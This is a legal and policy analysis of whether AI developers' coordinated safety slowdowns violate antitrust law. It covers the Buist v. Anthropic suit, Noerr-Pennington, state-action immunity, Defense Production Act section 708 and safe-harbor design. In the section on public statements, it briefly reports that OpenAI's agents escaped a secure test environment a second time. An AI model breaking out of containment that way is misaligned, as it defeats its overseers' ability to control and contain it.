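By November, Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

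In November, he also described the second step of his original plan differently. In September, he had said that companies would coordinate, with government support where that was legally difficult. In November, he summarized the step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. The November version is much easier to defend because the limit would come from the law.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles alone. It already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay. It has also delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Section 1 does not restrict these steps as long as Anthropic takes them by itself. They could still become evidence in the lawsuit, where the plaintiffs will want to know whether Anthropic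 decided alone.

### The claims in *Buist v. Anthropic*

The plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on September 18 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying US subscribers to those services.

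The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. They argue that an agreement among the main rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, who get less for their subscriptions. They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement, and a jury trial.

Every fact in the plaintiffs' complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report. The complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, calling the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

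The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. They told the court they do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs therefore share some of Amodei's fears about AI but object to competitors settling the matter among themselves.

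None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment the next day. No judge appears to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

### Do public statements show an agreement?

The companies will probably rely first on *Twombly*, the 2007 decision on parallel conduct. Telephone and internet subscribers had accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The phone companies had behaved alike, and one chief executive had publicly said that competing in another company's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. To avoid dismissal, plaintiffs have to state facts that make an agreement plausible.

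The *Buist* plaintiffs have better quotations than that, since the executives used words such as "agree". But agreeing with an opinion is different from promising to act on it. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Musk committed himself to very little by saying "Dario is right". None of the four leaders named a rate of progress, a model to delay or a date. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that putting the idea into practice would be harder.

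Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is a clearer commitment, but it does not help the plaintiffs much, because letting outside evaluators into both companies does not in itself worsen or delay either company's products. The statements are most definite about evaluators, where there is little harm to competition, and least definite about speed.

The plaintiffs can reply that courts have found agreements in public statements before. In a 1990 case about gasoline prices, the federal appeals court that covers California held that oil companies' public price announcements could help prove an agreement. In 2010 a judge in Georgia let passengers pursue Delta and AirTran over baggage fees, partly because of what airline executives had told investors. The airlines won in 2017, after years of collecting evidence. *Buist* could easily survive the first motion and fail later, as the baggage-fee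 case did.

Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best fact. If OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks by September 15, the three companies were in contact before Amodei published his essay. A judge might then read the replies of September 12 as the public part of a private discussion. Much depends on what the three were working on, because shared tests would support the companies' account, while a draft schedule for slowing down would support the plaintiffs'. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against it rests almost entirely on Musk's three words.

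Plaintiffs could also use the companies' own case for coordination against them. When there is no direct proof of an agreement, courts look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. AI executives have repeatedly said that no developer can safely slow down by itself, because its rivals would overtake it. If that is true and all four slow down, a jury could reasonably suspect that each had some assurance that the others would too.

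The companies could answer that the Hugging Face break-in gave each of them its own reason to be careful. OpenAI also had a later reason. A week after the lawsuit, a Fortune headline reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. An accident of its own can explain why a company pauses, even without a promise from a rival.

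The claim against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, because the plaintiffs can point to actual contact among the three companies. The claim against SpaceXAI is much weaker.

### Is asking the government for rules protected?

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies can ask the government for anticompetitive laws without violating the Sherman Act. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads ran a deceptive publicity campaign to get states to pass laws against long-distance trucking. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to hurt their competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended the protection to companies and unions that lobby executive officials.

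Amodei's request for a waiver and his proposals for legislation fit the doctrine well, as would a joint letter from all four companies asking Congress for a speed limit. The plaintiffs seem to have anticipated this defense, which would explain why they say they do not object to lobbying.

The *Noerr* doctrine does not protect a private slowdown that companies begin while they lobby. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their pay, and the city gave in. The lawyers argued that they were petitioning the government and that better pay would mean better representation. The Supreme Court still found the boycott illegal per se. It distinguished *Noerr*, where any harm to competition would have come from government action, because the lawyers had restrained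 competition themselves to make the government act.

The AI companies are therefore legally protected if they ask for a law and wait, but not if they agree to slow down first and ask for approval afterward. Altman's statement about not waiting is risky because it separates whatever OpenAI was doing from the request to the government.

The plaintiffs may also be able to use the waiver request as evidence. The Court said in a footnote in *Pennington* that a judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he understood that he was proposing coordination. But he also wrote that some kinds of coordination would require government support, which suggests he did not expect those kinds to begin without it. If a request for permission counts heavily against a company, careful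 lawyers will advise their clients not to make one.

### Can subscribers show harm?

The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay because of an antitrust violation have suffered an injury to their property, which makes subscribers suitable plaintiffs in one respect. However, the *Buist* plaintiffs claim that the agreement makes each subscription worth less than it would otherwise be, not that prices rose.

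To prove this, they would need to show what models the companies would have released without the agreement, and when, and how much more those models would have been worth to an ordinary user. An economist can compare a product's price before and after a cartel forms, but has no similar record for a chatbot that was never released. Many subscribers would also have noticed no difference, because they use Claude or ChatGPT for tasks that last year's models already handled well.

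The timing makes damages even harder to prove, because the plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, when the companies had barely had time to slow anything down. Every better model the four companies have released since then helps the defense. The plaintiffs can point to Anthropic's training delay, but they would have to show that it resulted from an agreement and that a subscriber lost something because of it.

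A court order would be easier to get, because the plaintiff would have to show only a threatened loss. The judge could forbid the companies from coordinating the speed of development. Such an order would not speed up AI progress if each company had decided to slow down for its own reasons, and a badly worded one could deter companies from holding harmless safety meetings.

Similar customers have already tried a different antitrust theory. ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the users' claims to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The comparison is rough because the *Buist* plaintiffs buy directly from the companies they accuse, which makes their injury less remote.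 But buying directly may also make arbitration a bigger problem for them, because OpenAI's own terms of use have for years required most US consumers to arbitrate and to give up class actions.

### An illustrative calculation of damages

These figures are invented to show how the damages would work. If the class had 10 million subscribers who each paid $20 a month for six months, they would have paid $1.2 billion in total. The damages would depend on how much value the slowdown removed.

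| Value lost (illustrative) | Loss per subscriber | Loss for the class | After trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.20 | $12 million | $36 million |
| 5% | $6 | $60 million | $180 million |
| 10% | $12 | $120 million | $360 million |

A subscriber who lost $6 would recover $18, which is far too little to justify a separate lawsuit. The plaintiffs therefore need the court to approve a class, and the companies have a strong incentive to prevent it.

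In the 5% case, joint and several liability would let the class collect the whole $180 million from any one participant. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981), that participant could not make the others pay their share. SpaceXAI could therefore owe as much as OpenAI if a jury found that Musk's reply had made the company part of the agreement.

These sums would not ruin any of the four companies. The companies may worry more about discovery, in which the plaintiffs could demand years of internal messages about safety incidents, rivals and release plans.

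### The administration's response

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360 reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions.

A company could sincerely want both a law and an antitrust exemption. If it believes AI is moving dangerously fast and Congress is slow, it might ask for permission to coordinate until a law passes. Ferguson's doubt is more persuasive if the company wants the exemption to last after the law passes, because the law would then limit its rivals while the exemption would let it privately agree with them on further limits.

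The companies' later request seems to have been broader than Amodei's. Law360 reports that the administration's accusation of "moat-digging" was about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. An official who would accept a waiver for a few safety conversations could reasonably refuse such an exemption.

According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan. Officials thus seem more comfortable with outside inspection than with an agreement on speed, and antitrust law also treats inspection more favorably. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so the administration's view may matter less in the next legislative debate, although Trump could still veto a bill.

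### Safety as cover for a cartel

Critics of the companies think the call to slow down serves the people making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to go public. A company in first place has the most to gain if everyone agrees to move more slowly. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

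A second commercial motive is to save money on training. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on it because their rivals do. If they all agreed to train less often, each could spend less without losing its place, and customers would keep paying for older models. This is what a cartel in innovation would look like, even if nobody discussed prices. The plaintiffs can find some support in Amodei's essay, which says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

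A slowdown limited to four companies would be a fragile cartel, though, because developers outside it, including Chinese ones, could use the time to catch up. The four would need a rule that also bound their competitors. That makes the "moat-digging" charge more plausible than the cartel charge when the companies ask for legislation, since large developers can absorb the cost of evaluators and audits more easily than a startup can.

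Anthropic answers that it has made sacrifices without waiting for anyone else. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and it has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Actions like these are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. The training delay is the most convincing because Anthropic could lose part of its lead, while it gives up relatively little by admitting evaluators, which may also reassure customers and investors. OpenAI's answer is implicit in Altman's statement that it would start without an exemption, since a company using safety to obtain legal immunity would be unlikely to say it could do without that immunity.

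Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they do not want the companies to stop talking about safety. They offer a way to structure the talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". It is sensible to separate the talks from the exemption. If the companies want only to compare tests and warn each other about dangerous behavior, they can probably do so now, with lawyers present and sales staff excluded, and an exemption would mainly save them legal fees.

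But an agreement to slow progress would be unlawful if a court treated it as an output restriction, however the talks were organized. Critics and executives have mostly argued about whether the safety concern is sincere, but under *Professional Engineers*, even a sincere concern does not justify an agreement that suppresses competition.

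## Cooperation supervised by a state or federal agency

Under *Professional Engineers*, judges cannot uphold a restraint on competition because it improves safety, but legislatures can permit one for that reason. Two existing legal routes let officials approve an agreement between competitors and protect it from antitrust suits: state-action immunity, which requires action by a state legislature, and section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which requires action by the president.

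### State-action immunity

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited how many raisins growers could sell, in order to keep prices up. The Court assumed the program would have been illegal as a private agreement, but held that the Sherman Act restrains private conduct, not a state acting as a government. As the law professor Alexander Volokh summarizes the reasoning, the legislators who passed the Act in 1890 surely did not mean to control the states' own policies. The case is a useful precedent for a coordinated pause because the raisin program also restricted output.

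Under *Parker*, however, a state cannot protect companies simply by authorizing them to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court turned that limit into a two-part test. The state must clearly articulate a policy of displacing competition and actively supervise the private conduct. California failed the second part. It required wine producers to file resale prices and wholesalers to follow them, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

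*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) held that a state agency needs supervision too if active members of the market control it. Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on the state board in that case, which had ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The supervisor cannot compete in the market. It must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and actually use its judgment. California therefore could not satisfy the test by creating an AI safety board and giving most of the seats to employees of developers A, B and C.

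### What California would have to do

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The proposal requires no action by Congress or the Trump administration. Just Security published the article 11 days after the *Buist* lawsuit.

To protect a coordinated pause under the Supreme Court's test, California would need to take roughly these steps:

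1. **State the policy.** A statute would say that developers may limit competition in training or releasing models when a specified danger appears.
2. **Appoint a supervisor.** The agency could hire outside evaluators, but its own officials would have to make the decisions.
3. **Review each agreement before it takes effect.** The agency would examine the evidence of danger and decide which models to include and for how long.
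4. **Keep reviewing it.** The agency would need the power to shorten or end a pause.
5. **Change state law.** State-action immunity applies only to federal antitrust law, so California would also have to exempt the conduct from its own.

In *Southern Motor Carriers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state can permit anticompetitive conduct without requiring it, so a state could let developers agree to pause without ordering them to.

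California's existing AI safety law, SB 53, would not be enough. It protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report incidents, according to Center Forward (2026), but it does not set out a policy of letting developers restrain competition. The difference between regulating safety and permitting restraints on competition decided a 2018 case about Seattle, which had let ride-hailing drivers bargain together over pay. Washington State had allowed its cities to regulate the industry for safety, but the federal appeals court that also covers California held that this did not permit them to replace competition.

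Gott (2025), in *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?*, uses the Seattle case to challenge AB 1340, a newer California law that lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively and declares that state-action immunity applies. He argues that federal law overrides the statute because the state board has only an administrative role and does not review prices. His argument is a good reason not to rely on a short law that simply declares safety agreements immune, but it is weaker against a program in which officials decide the terms of every pause.

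Suppose A and B ask the agency to approve a 60-day delay because both have models that can find and exploit software flaws. The agency's staff test the models and approve only 30 days. A and B would have immunity for those 30 days, but not for a private agreement to wait the other 30. Their talks about what to request would probably count as petitioning the government, as long as they did not start the delay first.

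### Staff, other states and Washington

The supervisor's staff would have to understand frontier models well enough to disagree with the companies that built them. Otherwise, their approval might be only a formality, like the one that failed in *Midcal*. Hiring would be slow and expensive. The Institute for Law & AI puts the default federal hiring process at about 100 days. A state might hire faster, but it would still need to recruit people to assess a dangerous model before one appeared.

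A pause approved in California would also affect customers everywhere. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that developers cannot afford to train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training affect the whole country. Opponents could therefore argue that California was unconstitutionally burdening interstate commerce. That argument is weaker against a voluntary pause than against a mandatory rule. California could also cite *Parker*, where the Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge even though more than 90% of the raisins left the state.

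Other states could still challenge an approved pause under their own antitrust laws. The Technology Policy Institute's *Golden State Antitrust Warriors* explains that these laws mostly follow the federal rules. But the pause would be immune from the federal rules, which is different from complying with them, so Ohio's attorney general could try to sue under Ohio law on behalf of customers who had to wait for a model. Developers would want several large states to pass similar laws, which would make the proposal much less simple.

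Congress could also block the program. It could narrow or abolish state-action immunity by statute, because *Parker* rests on the Court's reading of the Sherman Act. It could also override state AI laws directly. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) recounts that the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill on July 1, 2025, but Hung thinks the pressure to centralize power persists.

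In April 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's AI company against Colorado over the state's AI law. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Colorado's law imposed duties on companies, so a company had a reason to sue. Developers that had volunteered for a California program would have no such reason, but the Justice Department, a customer or an excluded rival might.

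California's politicians may not want such a program. The state's attorney general has opposed special antitrust treatment for particular industries, and in 2025 California tightened its antitrust law on pricing algorithms.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for letting the president put government orders ahead of private ones. Its section 708 lets the government invite competitors to cooperate for national defense and gives them an antitrust defense if they do. Companies cannot start the process themselves. The procedure, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, works as follows:

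1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. An official acting for the president gets the Attorney General's approval to consult the companies.
3. The official chairs the meetings at which companies develop the agreement, and the government keeps a transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.
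5. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor the agreement and can attend meetings held to carry it out. It expires after five years unless the government renews it.

The law firm White & Case (2020) notes that the defense covers civil and criminal cases, even for conduct that would otherwise be illegal per se. It also applies to state antitrust laws, an advantage over state-action immunity. The companies must prove that they followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. They lose the defense if the plaintiff shows that their purpose was to violate antitrust law.

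Recent administrations have used section 708 mainly to increase supply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies used it to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. The Justice Department approved agreements among nuclear fuel companies to secure enough fuel for American reactors. In a memorandum on June 11, 2026, President Trump found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The finding was meant to help munitions suppliers work together and produce more. A Pentagon official said the agreements would let the suppliers "essentially collude" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act*, 2026).

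The authority is still in force. Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists section 708 among the few provisions with no expiry date. If the rest of the act lapsed, opponents could still point out that the act defines national defense in a section that can expire.

AI policy writers have mentioned section 708 as a possible tool, but nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for using it on AI safety. The statute would probably allow such a plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) says the act defines national defense broadly enough to include preparing for national emergencies. An agreement to test models for bioweapons risks, or to fix software flaws that AI has found, would easily fit that definition.

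A pause is harder to justify under section 708 because it would reduce production, which the recent agreements were meant to increase. The section authorizes agreements that "help provide for the national defense", and delaying a model that could attack power stations arguably does so. The main obstacle is political. The administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", and it would now have to find that AI threatens national defense and invite them to cooperate. But its use of section 708 for munitions shows that it accepts supervised coordination among competitors when it wants the result.

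### A direct legal duty to pause

Lawmakers could also require developers to pause. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who obeyed a city's rent limits had not made an agreement with one another. The same would be true of developers that obeyed a pause law. A state that passed such a law would not have to meet the active-supervision test, although it would still need inspectors to enforce the law.

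| | State-supervised agreement | Section 708 agreement | Legal duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | A state legislature | The president | Congress or a state legislature |
| Which developers must pause | Those that join | Those that join | All those the law covers |
| Federal antitrust protection | Immunity for what officials approve | A defense that the companies must prove | No agreement to challenge |
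| Protection from other states' antitrust laws | None | The same defense | Very strong, for the same reason |
| Main weakness | Federal opposition and limited expertise | Depends on the president | Lawmakers must set the trigger in advance |

A legal duty has a safety advantage because it also applies to developers that would not volunteer. Anthropic has warned, in a passage quoted in Lawfare, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up". Neither kind of supervised agreement would stop an American developer that declined to join, and neither the agreements nor a legal duty would stop a developer in China. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel preferred rules set in advance to any exemption, saying that major developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to make AI safe.

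A supervised agreement can be more flexible than a duty imposed by statute. Officials and companies can respond to a danger that no legislature anticipated, and a state can try such an agreement without forcing anyone to stop work. But if a legislature is willing to impose a well-designed duty, developers have little need for an agreement.

### What supervision adds and costs

Supervision lets a government agency, rather than the competitors, decide whether a pause is justified. The 2026 collaboration bill would leave that decision to the developers. A state supervisor could refuse a delay longer than necessary, and under section 708 the Attorney General would have to consider less restrictive alternatives. The public could also hold the supervisor responsible if companies used a safety agreement to protect their profits.

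Supervised cooperation works only while the supervisor stays independent and in place. North Carolina let two hospitals in Asheville merge in 1995 in return for state oversight of their prices and profits. The state ended that oversight about two decades later, leaving a dominant hospital system without the controls that had justified the merger. A pause is easier to reverse than a merger, but developers could keep coordinating after supervision ended.

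In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes both antitrust immunity and a regulator devoted to AI. She argues that companies can capture one agency more easily than they can control many state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. She also says that companies can share safety information without permission to collude. Her objection is strongest when approval blocks everyone else's lawsuits, as it largely would under section 708. But private plaintiffs are poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a court may take years to decide. Congress could address part of her concern by letting outsiders challenge an approval in court.

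Setting up supervision also takes time. President Trump authorized officials to use section 708 against COVID-19 on March 27, 2020, and the main agreement took effect on August 17, nearly five months later. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model a week before release cannot wait that long.

A weakness is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. The Code of Federal Regulations partly addresses this by exempting activity under approved Section 708 agreements from the law on federal advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings. California would need a similar exception to its public-records law. But if the hearings are closed, customers and excluded rivals cannot challenge exaggerated claims of danger.

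Political control may be the largest drawback of government supervision. War on the Rocks describes the government's handling of frontier-model risks as opaque and "vulnerable to politics and personality". It cites closed-door pressure and emergency export controls, which temporarily took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. The Pentagon has also threatened to use the Defense Production Act's compulsory powers against Anthropic, in a dispute covered by Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. A developer negotiating a voluntary agreement would know that the same government could punish it in other ways. Officials might approve a pause only for companies they liked, or ask for military access to a model in return.

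The burdens of agency supervision are hard to justify for jailbreak warnings but easier to justify for a pause, which could seriously harm customers. Officials could reduce the delay by approving the trigger, the affected models and a maximum length in advance. Under section 708, an approved plan of action could let developers stop work as soon as a model failed. State-action immunity is less suited to advance approval, because a court might find that no official had actively supervised the pause until the agency had examined that particular failure.

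## Which purposes, activities and participants a safe harbor would cover

Unless a government supervisor can decide case by case which safety agreements to allow, a safe harbor has to define in advance the purposes, activities and participants it covers. The main laws and proposals define these very differently.

| Law or proposal | Purpose | Activities | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Research, testing, production or standards, whether or not they concern safety | Joint work under a contract, and standards development | Companies of any size |
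| 2015 cybersecurity exemption | Protecting computer systems | Exchanging threat information and defenses, and helping others respond | Companies, nonprofits and individuals, but not foreign government bodies |
| 2026 collaboration bill | Six named dangers | Sharing information and assistance, and delaying or limiting AI | The same, plus state and local governments |
| Section 708 agreement | National defense | Whatever officials approve | Companies that accept the government's invitation |
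| Competitive Enterprise Institute | AI safety and security in general | Joint risk reduction and information sharing | No size limit |
| Abbott | Objective technical and safety goals | Research, testing, standards and some information sharing | No size limit |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Evaluation, security, preventing misuse and making products work together | Joint evaluation, open standards and sharing technical information | No companies with market power, and no groups with a large share of a highly concentrated industry |

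### Named dangers or "AI safety" in general

The 2026 bill lists particular dangers, most of them catastrophic. The Competitive Enterprise Institute prefers a general category, and quotes a definition of AI safety based on the question "will this system behave as intended?" Almost any defect in an AI product could count as a safety problem under that definition. The choice between a list and a general category matters for four kinds of work at the edge of safety.

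**Bias.** Suppose developers A and B compare how often their models wrongly reject job applicants of different races. The bill would not protect them, but a safe harbor with a general safety purpose probably would, because a hiring tool that discriminates is not behaving as intended. The comparison is probably legal under current law anyway. An agreement on which political opinions a model may express would be riskier, since people disagree about what counts as bias. In February 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry in which it asked whether technology platforms' restrictions on users' speech had resulted from anticompetitive conduct. The agency might see common rules on bias as part of the same problem.

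**Child safety.** A chatbot that produces sexual images of children does grave harm, but the bill's list of six dangers doesn't include it. The omission may matter little in practice, because Google, Meta, Snap and other companies have used a program called Lantern since 2023 to share signals about accounts that exploit children, without a special antitrust exemption. Still, it would be odd to protect cooperation against distillation but not against child sexual exploitation, which Congress could define precisely enough to add to the list.

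**Copyright filtering.** Developers might work together on filters that stop their models from reproducing songs or novels. The bill does not cover this, because it describes theft of AI, not of the works used to train it. It is unclear whether a general safety purpose would cover it. Developers who discuss which works to filter may go on to discuss which works they need to license and what they will pay. ICLE, which generally favors safe harbors, warns that companies negotiating patent licenses as a group can act as a buyers' cartel, holding the price below the competitive level. Joint bargaining with publishers would raise the same concern, so copyright is best left out of the safe harbor.

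**Reliability.** The Competitive Enterprise Institute's category covers false statements and model drift, a change in a system's performance over time. The U.S. Senate bill would cover an unreliable model only in special cases, such as when its failure could disrupt critical infrastructure or when someone has tampered with its training data in a way that creates one of the listed dangers. Andreessen Horowitz says AI companies often compete on measurable differences in reliability, safety and security. If so, they should be free to share a method for counting errors but not to agree on how many errors are acceptable.

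Companies also compete on safety. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential part of competition between AI companies, which can suffer commercially if they fall short of public expectations. Even a short list of dangers therefore covers some matters where customers benefit from competition.

A list can also omit dangers that its drafters did not foresee. The bill includes chemical and biological weapons but not conventional explosives, and it would not obviously cover a model with an extraordinary ability to manipulate voters. It applies the same list of six dangers to tests, warnings and delays. Congress could let an agency add dangers after public notice. Or it could protect tests and warnings that serve a general safety purpose, and keep the list only for delays. The second approach seems better, because an unnecessary warning does customers very little harm, while an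 unnecessary delay can do them a great deal.

### Good faith, primary purpose and exclusive purpose

Much safety work also has a commercial motive. Suppose developers A and B spend six weeks building a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. They spend two of those weeks reducing how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake, because business customers have complained.

Under a good-faith test, A and B would qualify if they honestly meant to prevent cyberattacks. Their wish to please customers would matter only if it showed that the security purpose was a pretext. They would also pass a primary-purpose test, since they spent most of their time on security. They might well fail an exclusive-purpose test, because a third of the project had another aim. They could reply that nobody will use a filter that blocks too much, so the two weeks spent on complaints were security work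 too. If they had spent five weeks on the complaints and one on cyberattacks, they would probably also fail the primary-purpose test and could qualify only under the good-faith test.

The drafting has become stricter. The Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft, which Felstead quotes, protected sharing "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating" a risk from frontier models. The antitrust clause of the 2015 cybersecurity act is similarly simple. The 2026 bill requires good faith and an exclusive purpose, although it allows an "insubstantial part" of an action to have other aims. None of the laws and proposals in the table uses a primary-purpose test.

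Federal tax rules for charities use very similar language about insubstantial parts, so judges might look to tax cases for guidance. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that one substantial noneducational purpose was enough to lose a tax exemption for organizations operated exclusively for educational or similar purposes, however important the educational work. If judges read the bill this way, a substantial commercial motive would defeat the defense even where safety mattered much more.

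A primary-purpose test would be more forgiving but not much more predictable. Courts have used one to decide whether a company can keep a message to its lawyers confidential when the message has both legal and business aims. In 2014 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote that finding the one primary purpose of such a message can be "an inherently impossible task". Finding the primary purpose of a filter can be just as hard when a single design choice both improves security and pleases customers.

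The exclusive-purpose test also conflicts with the ordinary antitrust defense. Under the rule of reason, A and B would want to prove that their filter made both products more attractive, because courts count that as a benefit to competition. But a plaintiff could use the same evidence to show a commercial purpose under the bill. Although A and B could raise both defenses in one case, they would have to be careful how they described the project from the first planning meeting.

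An exclusive-purpose test makes sense for delays, where a hidden commercial motive could do the most harm, but it is stricter than necessary for joint testing and warnings. Good faith would be enough for those if the law also clearly specified which subjects the companies may not discuss. Under the bill as written, A and B would be wise to run the work on customer complaints as a separate project and rely on the rule of reason for it.

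### Activities ranked by antitrust risk

Felstead lists the main forms that cooperation between AI developers could take. Ranked from the lowest antitrust risk to the highest, they are roughly as follows:

1. **Shared methods.** Developers exchange techniques for testing models or for training them to refuse dangerous requests. They could publish most of this material, so sharing it reveals little about their commercial plans.
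2. **Incident reports.** One developer tells others about an accident or a near miss. The report may reveal something about a customer or an unreleased model, but the developer can usually remove those details.
3. **Joint testing.** The risk is very low for models already on sale. It is higher for unreleased models, because a competitor with access may be able to infer commercially sensitive facts.
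4. **Pooled computing.** Developers share chips for safety research. They may learn one another's costs and capacity, and they could be tempted to buy chips together or limit how much computing each uses for other work.
5. **Common standards.** Developers agree on a test or safeguard that products should meet. This affects product design and can keep other companies out of the market.
6. **Joint staged release.** Developers agree that only selected users will get their new models at first. Everyone else has to wait.
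7. **Pauses.** Developers agree to stop training or to release nothing, so all customers have to wait.

The first four are probably lawful already if the companies keep prices and product plans out of them. Felstead thinks courts would quite possibly uphold most such cooperation under the rule of reason. Pooled computing is the least certain, but Abbott makes a good case that joint projects to build data centers and secure electricity can increase supply.

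For these activities, a safe harbor would mainly provide certainty. The 2015 exemption already covers warnings about stolen models, so the Office of Senator Adam Schiff goes too far in saying that "no equivalent protection exists for AI threat-sharing". But companies without a contract have no statutory protection when they warn each other about a dangerous result in a biology test.

Common standards need more protection than the first four, because the research statute protects a standards organization but not the developers that take part in it. Most standards that only describe how to run a test are probably lawful. A standard becomes riskier when developers also agree not to sell anything that fails it.

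Joint staged releases and pauses need protection most. Existing law protects them only if government officials approve them first. A single company can stage a release, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model, but a court might treat a joint limit on releases as an output restriction.

The 2026 bill treats staged releases and pauses alike, although staged releases are easier to justify. They let some customers use the models immediately, for example to fix flaws in important software. A pause on training gives nobody access and may also delay useful research. Congress could reasonably protect staged releases without protecting pauses. People who think the main danger comes from training ever more capable models would then have to make the case for pauses separately.

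### Which companies could take part

A safe harbor limited to frontier developers would cover the models most likely to be dangerous and would give few companies a chance to abuse it. But those companies also have the most power over customers. Congress would also have to define a frontier developer, and a threshold based on computing power could soon be out of date as companies find ways to train models with less of it.

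Andreessen Horowitz would do nearly the reverse. It argues that the largest companies have often kept collaborating despite the legal uncertainty, citing Microsoft's decision in May 2025 to adopt a Google standard for linking AI agents. That example is weak evidence about safety work, because adopting a published standard for connecting products involves far less sensitive information than testing a rival's unreleased model.

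Startups have a good claim to protection for sharing warnings, especially if their products are built on a leading model and have the same weaknesses. According to Just Security, the 2026 bill would protect small developers as well as members of the Frontier Model Forum. This reasoning doesn't extend to a pause, because a startup with no comparable model has nothing to hold back.

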